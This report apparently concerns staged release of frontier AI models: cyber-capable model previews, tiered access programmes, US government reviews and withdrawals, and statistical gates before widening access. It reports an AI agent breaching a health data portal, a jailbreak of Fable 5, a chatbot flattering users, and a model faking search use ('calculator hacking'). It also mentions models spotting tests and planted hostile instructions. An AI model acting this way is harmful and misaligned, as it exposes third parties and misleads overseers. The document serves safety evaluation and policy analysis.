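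Limits on money or users do not contain an agent with open internet access. Even one user's agent can expose people anywhere, and those people may be unable to respond if they do not know it has reached them. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and nobody told the government until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The portal's operators and the patients whose data it handles were not in any user cohort. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

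Network access needs its own stages. An agent can start in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no connection to outside systems, and then be allowed to reach a short list of approved addresses whose owners have agreed to the access. Later it can read public web pages more widely, with forms, logins and uploads still blocked. The developer should enforce these limits outside the agent, because an agent that is only told to follow them can misread the instruction and exceed them.

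### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic widened access to Mythos Preview and its successors between February and October 2026.

| Date | New users |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff, with an early version |
| 7 April | 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, once they met security requirements |
| 9 June | The public, with Fable 5, a safeguarded model of the same class |
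| 6 October | Security professionals approved for one of three access tiers |

Anthropic chose a limited preview, which its policy on catastrophic risks did not require, because its tests had shown that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. The other organisations built or maintained critical software and could use the model to scan both that software and open-source code.

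Partners could use the model only for defensive security work. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (small pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners agreed to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

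*Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) gave early results after 45 days. Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of that severity, and considered the model's false alarm rate better than human testers'. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

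Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Human reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. These independent checks are stronger evidence than the partners' totals, because the partners have an interest in the programme's success. The checks support the model's ability to find flaws but suggest that its severity ratings needed human review.

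Repairs were much slower. Open-source maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write repairs. The count was early and probably missed some fixes, but it reveals a weakness in giving defenders a head start. Attackers can still exploit a flaw that defenders have found but not repaired, and a leaked list of such flaws would make attacks easier. The length of the stage should depend on how fast defenders can repair software, and the developer may do more good by paying for repairs than by admitting another group to search for flaws.

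In June Anthropic added organisations from more than 15 countries and from industries the first cohort had largely missed, including power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Choosing defenders by how many people an attack could affect is sensible, but it favours large organisations. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need advanced tools, and expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

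The preview could not show whether safeguards would stop hostile users, because the partners were mostly well-known organisations with a reason to cooperate. Developers often test a new model and its safeguards together, but Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first. People who get past the safeguards in that test don't gain access to the most powerful model.

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. It released Fable 5 a week later. The safeguards were presumably in late testing by then, but the statement is hard to reconcile with the release. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the less restricted counterpart, only to vetted partners. Within days, a US government directive led it to take both models offline temporarily.

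### Tiered access for security work

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's selection of a few dozen organisations with OpenAI's programme, which let many more people apply. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and in April began extending it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI argued that a company should not decide centrally who may defend themselves. It wanted to rely on objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate them over time. OpenAI still released GPT-5.4-Cyber, its most permissive model at that point, first to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

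*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access OpenAI had by May. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders were refused less often. A smaller group protecting critical infrastructure could try GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI had trained that model mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

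OpenAI illustrated the levels with a published flaw in a web programming tool. The default model refused to write code that exploits the flaw and offered safer help, such as a program that checks which version of the tool is installed. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the code, which a defender could use to test a repair, but refused to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program for attacking the site and tried it on a local test server, where it broke in and retrieved system information. The risk increases from knowing how an attack works to carrying one out, and OpenAI asks for stronger verification at each level.

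Anthropic moved towards a similar system in October. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers:

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Approved users | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
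| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None set |

All three tiers prohibit extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities. The higher tiers require background checks and company-controlled devices, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the Specialized tier. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait. An approved organisation may work on its own systems but needs separate permission to serve customers. In one permitted arrangement, its staff operate the model and customers receive only finished work, so people Anthropic has not vetted never instruct the model.

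Identity checks establish who holds an account, but not what that person will do or who might steal the account. Both companies therefore require stronger login security for their more permissive models. Defenders also have to accept less privacy to use more capable tools. Anthropic normally stores users' data to look for misuse, and OpenAI warned in April that customers whose data it could not keep might face limits.

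The tiers also give AI companies influence over who succeeds in the security industry, as Axios pointed out. A small testing firm without recognised credentials must show Anthropic a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work, which a new competitor may not have. In an earlier version of the programme's page, Anthropic said it was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and considered whether a government might compel access. These concerns about misuse are reasonable, but they require judgements that objective criteria cannot settle. Anthropic publishes the reasons for refusal and lets applicants try again, which makes its decisions somewhat easier to challenge.

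### Gemini 4 Carbon

Google moved faster with Gemini 4 Carbon, a model for programming, security and other long technical tasks. Mediafax's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon* reports that Google opened the model to a selected group of cybersecurity specialists on 28 October 2026. It planned to admit trusted partners through the Fairwind Program next, and then developers, companies and ordinary users. Fairwind already had more than 650 partners when Google described it in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, and it requires protections such as multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login.

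Business Today's *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model for cybersecurity and coding* reported that Google wanted to keep evaluating its safeguards and gather feedback from the first users. The model had scored 88.2% on a test of finding software flaws and 54.8% on a test of exploiting them. Google ran both tests without the model's usual safeguards, so the scores indicate what an attacker might gain by bypassing those safeguards, but not how hard that would be.

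About two weeks after the first release, Google extended Carbon to subscribers of its AI Ultra plan and to paying developers and businesses. The Free Press Journal's *Google Brings Gemini 4 Carbon To AI Mode In Search* reports that users of the search version had to be adults with personal accounts and were subject to daily usage limits. Payment and account checks make misuse harder, but anyone willing to pay may still get in, so this group was much more likely than the first to include attackers.

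Anthropic had taken about nine weeks from announcing its first partners to releasing a safeguarded model to the public. Two weeks may have been enough for Google's specialists to find obvious faults and for its engineers to adjust the safeguards. But it left defenders little time to repair their software with Carbon, since high- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch.

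## Meeting the stages that governments require or request

Frontier developers mostly choose their own stages, but governments can require or request them. In California, a driverless car company must go through a fixed series of stages before it can serve the public. No US law requires such stages for language models, but in June 2026 federal officials caused Anthropic to withdraw two models and OpenAI to limit the release of a third.

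### California's permits for driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires a manufacturer to test its autonomous vehicles first with a driver who can take over, and then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. New rules in April 2026 updated the DMV's requirements and opened the state to driverless freight and transit vehicles, according to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

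Automotive Fleet reports that manufacturers must now complete 50,000 miles in each of the two testing stages for light vehicles, and 500,000 miles in each for heavy vehicles. Manufacturers must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle's hardware, software and operation are safe. Heavy vehicles must drive at least 200,000 of their total of one million miles in California, according to the law firm Covington (2026).

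The mileage requirement can expose common faults but gives little evidence about rare ones. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every death on the road, so a car could be far more dangerous than a human driver and still complete 50,000 miles without killing anyone. The safety case therefore has to provide most of the evidence about severe accidents.

A manufacturer that already has a permit must get it modified before making any of seven kinds of change, including changes to the level of automation or the days of operation. Covington considers this a substantial burden because a modification adds further mileage requirements. The rule has the same purpose as treating a model update as a new deployment.

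The state can also move a company back a stage, as California did with Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On 2 October 2023 a car driven by a person struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, and she fell into the path of a driverless Cruise car, according to the suspension order from the California DMV (2023). The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October the department immediately suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, with no end date.

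According to CBS News, the department decided that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. KQED reported that the company had failed to disclose full details of the collision. Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver, so it could still gather evidence with someone present to intervene. But the suspension came 22 days after the accident. A regulator that relies on a company's account of a fault may respond late if that account is incomplete.

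The permits control what a car may do more tightly than how many cars a company may run. San Francisco asked the state's Public Utilities Commission, which shares authority over driverless cars with the DMV, to expand services in increments and only after companies met safety requirements. The commission instead allowed unlimited expansion. *City Attorney applauds DMV decision and reiterates call on CPUC* (2023), from the San Francisco City Attorney, urged the commission to reverse that decision. Once a company had the state's permits to run cars without a driver, it could expand its service very quickly.

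### The executive order of 2 June 2026

US federal law has no equivalent of these permits for language models. Instead, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of models whose hacking abilities exceed a threshold. Officials set the threshold through classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

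Under the order, a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to select those partners. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

The order places the 30 days before the first release to trusted partners, although several news reports, including one by PPC Land (2026), described them as coming before public release. If a developer followed the review with a four-week preview, the public might wait about two months.

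Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that Trump had abandoned a draft with a 90-day window the month before, and that officials had earlier described to companies a version that would have made review mandatory. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed in 2024 to let a federal body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models, and that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had since made similar agreements. The order added a secret threshold and a role for officials in choosing the first outside users.

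The order's stated purpose is to protect critical infrastructure. Agencies must help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. The order also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate how software flaws are found and how fixes are distributed. This could ease the problem Anthropic had with Claude Mythos Preview, when partners found flaws much faster than maintainers could fix them.

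### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a government directive barring all foreign nationals from both models. It applied to those inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The directive relied on export controls, which can treat giving a foreign employee access to a technology as an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that a company might also breach such controls if its internal tools sent foreign employees' requests to a restricted model.

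Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers. They had prompted Fable to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration code.

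Anthropic had a stake in this result, but outside experts also criticised the government. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risk beyond those that other public models already posed. He said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the action, the Los Angeles Times reported. The government may have had classified information that Stamos lacked. But if it acted only on the Amazon report, withdrawing Fable removed little of the danger, because attackers could do the same work with models that remained available.

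The dispute also showed that there was no standard for withdrawing a model. US officials had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, and Anthropic had said publicly that some jailbreaks would probably get through, but the two sides had not agreed beforehand how serious a jailbreak would have to be before the model was withdrawn. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough for withdrawal, no frontier developer could release a new model. This is probably only a slight exaggeration, since the company knew of no safeguard in the industry that resists every narrow attack.

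Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for judging jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure, based on Anthropic's tests. Developers benefit from low scores, so they should not be the only ones who write or apply the scale.

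On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to help with tests, and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Other developers can learn little from that phrase about how to avoid the same treatment.

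### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed officials its plans for the GPT-5.6 models before launching them on 26 June. At the government's request, it began with a preview for about 20 organisations. Sol, the most capable of the three models, had drawn attention for its abilities in programming, biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI said Sol did not reach the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity because, in tests on two web browsers, it found flaws but did not build a complete working attack on its own.

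Accounts differ on who chose the 20 partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government which partners were taking part. NDTV Profit, carrying a Bloomberg report, wrote that the government had approved the names. According to McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, chief executive Sam Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". The developer alone chooses the cohort if the government only receives a list, but the government can veto any partner if it must approve each name.

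OpenAI complied with the process but said such government control of access should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, security workers and partners abroad. It accepted a short preview because it considered this the surest way to a wide release within weeks, while officials worked out a repeatable procedure.

The New Indian Express reported that the partners were all based in the United States, but that their employees overseas could use the models too. Two weeks earlier, the government had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's models, even if they lived in the United States. Officials may have judged Sol less dangerous or realized that a rule based on nationality was impractical. They did not publish criteria that would explain the different treatment.

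CAISI evaluated the models during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and the company resolved them. He also said a company that wants to release powerful models widely should be able to support its safety claims. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI began the public release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview started, once the administration had approved it. At that point Mythos 5 was still available only to a narrow group of American organisations.

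OpenAI also wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards would interrupt legitimate work. It could learn little about typical users from twenty selected partners, so a better justification for the preview is that it gave officials time to run their own tests on the models.

### What became of the review framework

The White House finished the framework in August and presented it to companies on August 4, but did not publish it. According to people briefed on the meetings, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either condition. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it excludes open-weight models and that officials from various parts of the administration, rather than a single agency, conduct the review.

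During the 30 days, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who uses it and limit its employees' access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, points out that earlier proposals often neglected internal use. The restriction would reduce the danger from a new model working on the company's own systems. But it could interrupt the stage in which staff find faults during ordinary work, unless they have already finished it. Officials reportedly asked for models as close to release as possible, which suggests they expect internal use to come first. In that case, any damage from internal use would happen before the review.

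The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 29 September, Trump and the leading companies signed a separate set of voluntary guidelines. The companies agreed to give outside experts access to their development process so that the experts could warn of problems. In *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, Sanger (2026) doubts that voluntary promises are enough, because companies had discovered most of that summer's incidents with AI agents only after they happened. Outside experts could give earlier warning than a review just before release, but only if they can see the relevant records and the company must respond to their reports.

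### European and state law

The European Union comes closest to writing staged release of language models into its rules. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) requires developers that sign it to choose suitable safeguards for the most capable models, and lists staged access as one of several options. Its examples include giving API access only to vetted users, widening access gradually based on monitoring, and not offering the weights for download at first.

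Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives a developer a way to show that it meets its duties under the EU's binding AI Act. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it has assessed and reduced serious risks. European law can therefore push a developer towards staged deployment when its other safeguards are weak, but it sets no fixed sequence of stages like California's for self-driving cars.

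The main US state laws on frontier AI do not require developers to deploy models in stages. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

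These laws can still make a developer's own stages more binding. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, so a company whose framework promises a limited preview can face a penalty for skipping the preview. Companies can avoid this risk by keeping their frameworks vague, which gives them a reason to promise less. Auditors could counter this incentive by stating publicly where a framework is too vague to check.

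### Proposals for federal law

In early December 2026, Congress had several proposals that would give the government more power over releases. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three main ones. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Form | Effect on the timing of a release |
|---|---|---|
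| MONITOR Act | Proposed by Senator Adam Schiff | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators would work inside companies, and the government could limit how fast capabilities grow |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed by Representative Lori Trahan | The government could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
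| Dario Amodei's plan | Essay by Anthropic's chief executive | A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next |

The MONITOR Act would create the clearest gate before public release, since a developer could not release a system without the regulator's agreement. Approval alone would not create stages, because the regulator could approve immediate release to everyone. It could also make approval conditional on a small first cohort and a second review.

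Amodei's waiting period applies earlier, when a company uses a model in its own research. His plan would also let the government block risky training, which might prevent harm that checks before public release could not catch. The SAFE AI Act draft would also regulate what companies do internally, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. At the recent pace, developers could release several generations of models in that time.

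### Who should choose the first users

The strongest argument for involving the state is that it has information developers lack. Intelligence agencies may know which power companies foreign hackers are attacking, and civilian agencies know which small hospitals and utilities depend on vulnerable software. Without government involvement, a developer may favour its largest customers or partners who will publicise its product. OpenAI argued in June that democratic governments, not individual companies, should make decisions about AI safety, and called for mandatory federal testing of the most powerful models before release.

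But the government can have interests of its own. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government's role in choosing partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic had sued. Altman confirmed in July that OpenAI was discussing a possible government stake in the company, which could give officials a financial interest in a developer whose releases they review. These interests make unpublished criteria harder to defend, because outsiders cannot tell whether officials based a decision on security or favouritism. They do not prove that politics decided how officials treated the two companies.

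Smaller developers have a related worry that customers will prefer models the government has reviewed. The review is voluntary, but many smaller companies appear unlikely to qualify for it. Open-weight developers avoid the delay but could also lose customers who prefer reviewed models. Mandatory review might treat companies more equally in principle, though a large company could more easily hire the staff and withstand the delay.

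Limiting the first users to Americans also has a downside for American security. Much of the software that US companies rely on comes from open-source maintainers in other countries. If those maintainers cannot use a model to find and fix flaws, their American users stay exposed too. The European Commission had reached an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos by 1 June, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner under the new framework.

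A long preview is also less useful to defenders if attackers have a capable model of their own. The US framework does not apply to Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba, and *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) quotes a policy adviser who said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for their open models. OpenAI continued to stage access to its strongest security models after the summer, offering GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of vetted customers in November. *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports complaints from some security researchers that limits on the company's programme for defenders left them behind attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. This is a reason to admit qualified defenders quickly, but it does not justify giving everyone a model that is much better at attacks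 than any they can already download.

The government and the developer could divide the work. Officials could nominate critical organisations that the developer has overlooked and object to particular users for stated security reasons. The developer would check applicants against published criteria and admit those that qualify. Officials would have a fixed period to object, after which access would widen unless they gave a reason for further delay. A refused organisation could appeal.

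Trahan argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, where the public can see and question it. Such an agency would be better placed to hear appeals than the loose group of officials who reviewed the first models. It could keep the hacking tests secret so that nobody trains a model to pass them, but the rules for choosing users need not be secret. Organisations that want early access to a language model should be able to read the conditions for getting it and the grounds for losing it, as driverless-car companies in California can for their permits.

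## Setting the evidence needed before access widens

A gate is a set of rules, fixed before the results arrive, for deciding whether to admit more users. The rules cover what staff will measure, what thresholds the system must meet, how long the stage must last, who decides, and what happens if the system fails.

### What a gate contains

Take the invented assistant again, which would handle 100,000 conversations a day at full release. A gate between its 1% stage and a 10% stage could look like this:

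| Part of the gate | Example |
|---|---|
| Measures | Harmful answers that a reviewer has confirmed, and conversations in which the assistant fails to solve the customer's problem |
| Pass marks | No confirmed harm, and no clear rise in failures above the old version's 2.0% |
| Minimum duration | 14 days |
| Decision-maker | The head of customer safety, who is not responsible for meeting the launch date |
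| On failure | All users return to the old version, and the count restarts after the repair |

A gate can catch only the faults that staff measure. A chatbot may answer accurately and still do harm by flattering its users, as a version of GPT-4o did before OpenAI rolled it back in 2025.

The company should set the pass marks before it has any results, because people who want to launch can usually find a reason to call a disappointing result good enough. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends that developers specify risk thresholds in advance and prepare to pause a deployment if the promised safeguards are missing.

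The company should also fix the settings of each test. OpenAI published the best scores its GPT-6 Astra model achieved at any level of effort, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told the magazine that re-running tests under different conditions is quick and helps with marketing. The best score is a sensible measure of what a model could do for an attacker, who would also look for the best settings, but not of how often it will mislead ordinary users, who mostly keep the defaults.

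A minimum duration prevents a manager from ending the stage after one morning of good results. Two weeks would cover both weekday and weekend users, though harms that build up over months take longer to appear. OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, just after reports that it had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Its head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, said automation had helped it strike a good balance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Automation can make tests run faster, but users still take just as long to come across a fault.

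The decision-maker needs the authority to refuse wider access, and access should stay as it is until that person decides. The gate can also set consequences by severity, so that one confirmed serious harm ends the stage immediately while a slightly high failure rate only prevents the next expansion. After a repair, earlier conversations without failures no longer count in full, because the repair may have introduced a new fault.

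### How many clean conversations are enough

A clean record only puts an upper limit on the harm rate. If each conversation causes harm with probability p, the chance of seeing no harm in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. So after 3,000 clean conversations, the company can be 95% confident that the harm rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

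That is not very reassuring, because a rate of 1 in 1,000 would harm 100 people a day at full release. The fault in the earlier example, which harmed one person in every 2,000 conversations, would have a 22% chance of harming no one in 3,000 conversations. If the company will accept at most one harm a day at full release, it has to rule out rates above 1 in 100,000.

| Harm rate to rule out | Clean conversations needed | Time at a 1% stage | Time at full traffic |
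|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days | 43 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 days | 7 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 300 days | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 8 years | 30 days |

These figures hold only if staff recognise every harm. If their monitor catches only half, they see harms at half the true rate and need twice as many clean conversations. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 would then take 600,000 conversations, or 600 days at the 1% stage. The company can estimate how much the monitor catches by testing it on conversations known to be harmful. If those are easier to recognise than real cases, the estimate will be too high and 600,000 conversations will be too few.

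A no-harm rule can also reject a system that is good enough. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000 and the true rate is 1 in 3,000. The system has a 63% chance of causing at least one harm in 3,000 conversations and failing the test. For mild harms, the company could instead allow one harm in a test of 4,700 conversations, which rules out a rate of 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence. The system would then pass 54% of the time instead of 37%. But the company has to choose this rule before testing starts. If it switches only after the first harm appears, the system gets a second chance to pass and the confidence falls below 95%.

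Evidence accumulates faster as access gradually widens. Three clean days at 1% rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, so a 10% stage should harm at most ten people a day. Three clean days at 10% rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, so full release should also harm at most ten a day. In general, if traffic grows g-fold after d clean days, the upper limit on harms per day at the next stage is 3g/d, however large the current stage is. To keep that limit at one a day, the company would need 30 clean days before each tenfold increase.

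### Comparing the new version with the old one

For common faults, the company usually wants to know whether the new version is worse than the old one. Suppose the old assistant fails in 2.0% of conversations and the company wants to detect a rise to 2.5%, which would mean 500 more failures a day at full release. The number of conversations it needs with each version is:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.020 × 0.980 + 0.025 × 0.975) / 0.005² ≈ 13,800

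The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, counting both apparent improvements and declines. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a rise half as large would take about four times as many conversations.

At the 1% stage, collecting 13,800 conversations takes 14 days. The company can shorten this by using more of the old version's conversations, since that version still handles 99,000 a day. By the same formula, the new version then needs only about 7,700 conversations, which take eight days to collect.

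A company should normally admit people rather than individual conversations, but this pushes the number of conversations it needs back up. One person's conversations tend to resemble each other, so ten from the same user provide less information than ten from different users. If each user has ten conversations and the correlation between the outcomes of those conversations is 0.1, the company needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many conversations.

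Even then, a real rise to 2.5% has a one in five chance of going undetected. A statistically non-significant result does not show that the new version is as safe as the old one, particularly if the stage was small.

### Looking at the results more than once

The 5% chance of a false alarm applies if staff test the data once, at the end of the stage. In practice they check a dashboard every day, and each check gives random variation another chance to look like a fault. With ten evenly spaced checks, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19%. With 20 checks it is about 25%. Repeated checks can also let a bad system through if the team may widen access as soon as the numbers look good, because random variation can make a bad system look good on any one day.

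Sequential tests correct for repeated looks at the data by requiring stronger evidence at each one. For ten planned looks, Stuart Pocock's method replaces the usual 5% significance cut-off with about 1% each time, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. The O'Brien–Fleming method requires very strong evidence early on and close to the usual standard at the end. It suits a company that wants to stop early only for a large problem.

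If staff want to check the results after every conversation, they can keep a running score. The score starts at 1, and they multiply it by 1.25 after each failure and by about 0.995 after each success. Each multiplier is the probability of that outcome at a failure rate of 2.5% divided by its probability at 2.0% (0.025/0.020 and 0.975/0.980). If the true rate is still 2.0%, the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often staff check. They can therefore stop the stage as soon as the score reaches 20.

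The score takes about 5,000 conversations on average to reach 20 if the failure rate has risen to 2.5%, but about 750 if the rate has risen to 4%, which takes less than a day at the 1% stage. The test therefore detects severe faults quickly. However, it requires an accurate estimate of the old failure rate, and a low score after a few hours does not justify ending the stage early.

### Finding rare harms before release

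Small stages catch common faults, so the company has to look for rare, severe harms before release.

A developer can get 300,000 conversations without exposing anyone to the new model by reusing old ones, since the old assistant produces that many in about three days. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about using tools. After release, the team ran the same checks on live conversations to see how accurate its predictions had been.

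For misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted a rise or a fall 84% of the time. In the categories where the team could compare it with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts. It was less reliable at predicting the rates themselves. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4 and later measured 35.2, so a gate that relied on the prediction and had a limit of ten per 100,000 would have let the model through.

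Overall, the predicted rates for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Many of the rates had barely changed. Replaying conversations is therefore most useful for noticing large changes and new kinds of fault. Williams and colleagues found that replaying conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before the first model with that fault came out.

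Replays also reduce the risk that a model recognises a test and behaves better than it otherwise would. When the team asked a model to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of conventional test runs as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was close to the rate for real ones.

An organisation without its own logs can use a public collection such as WildChat, which contains chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. With WildChat, the method was right 64% of the time when predicting which of two models would misbehave less. That is better than guessing, but too weak to base a release decision on.

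Replays still miss the rarest harms. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Users may also ask a more capable model for things they never asked of the old one. Testers therefore have to create dangerous situations deliberately. They can ask for help with a weapon, hide hostile instructions in a web page that an agent will read, or leave a password where the agent could misuse it. A failure that is extremely rare in ordinary use may appear in one in ten of these tests.

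Deliberate attacks can show that a harm is possible, but not how often it will happen. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, OpenAI acknowledges this about its own use of AI agents as hostile testers, because the results depend on the testers' methods, access and resources. A developer needs the replays to estimate how often a harm will happen and the attacks to find the worst cases.

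### Open-source tools for testing before release

Four free tools cover much of this work. The versions below were current on 9 November 2026, according to Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026).

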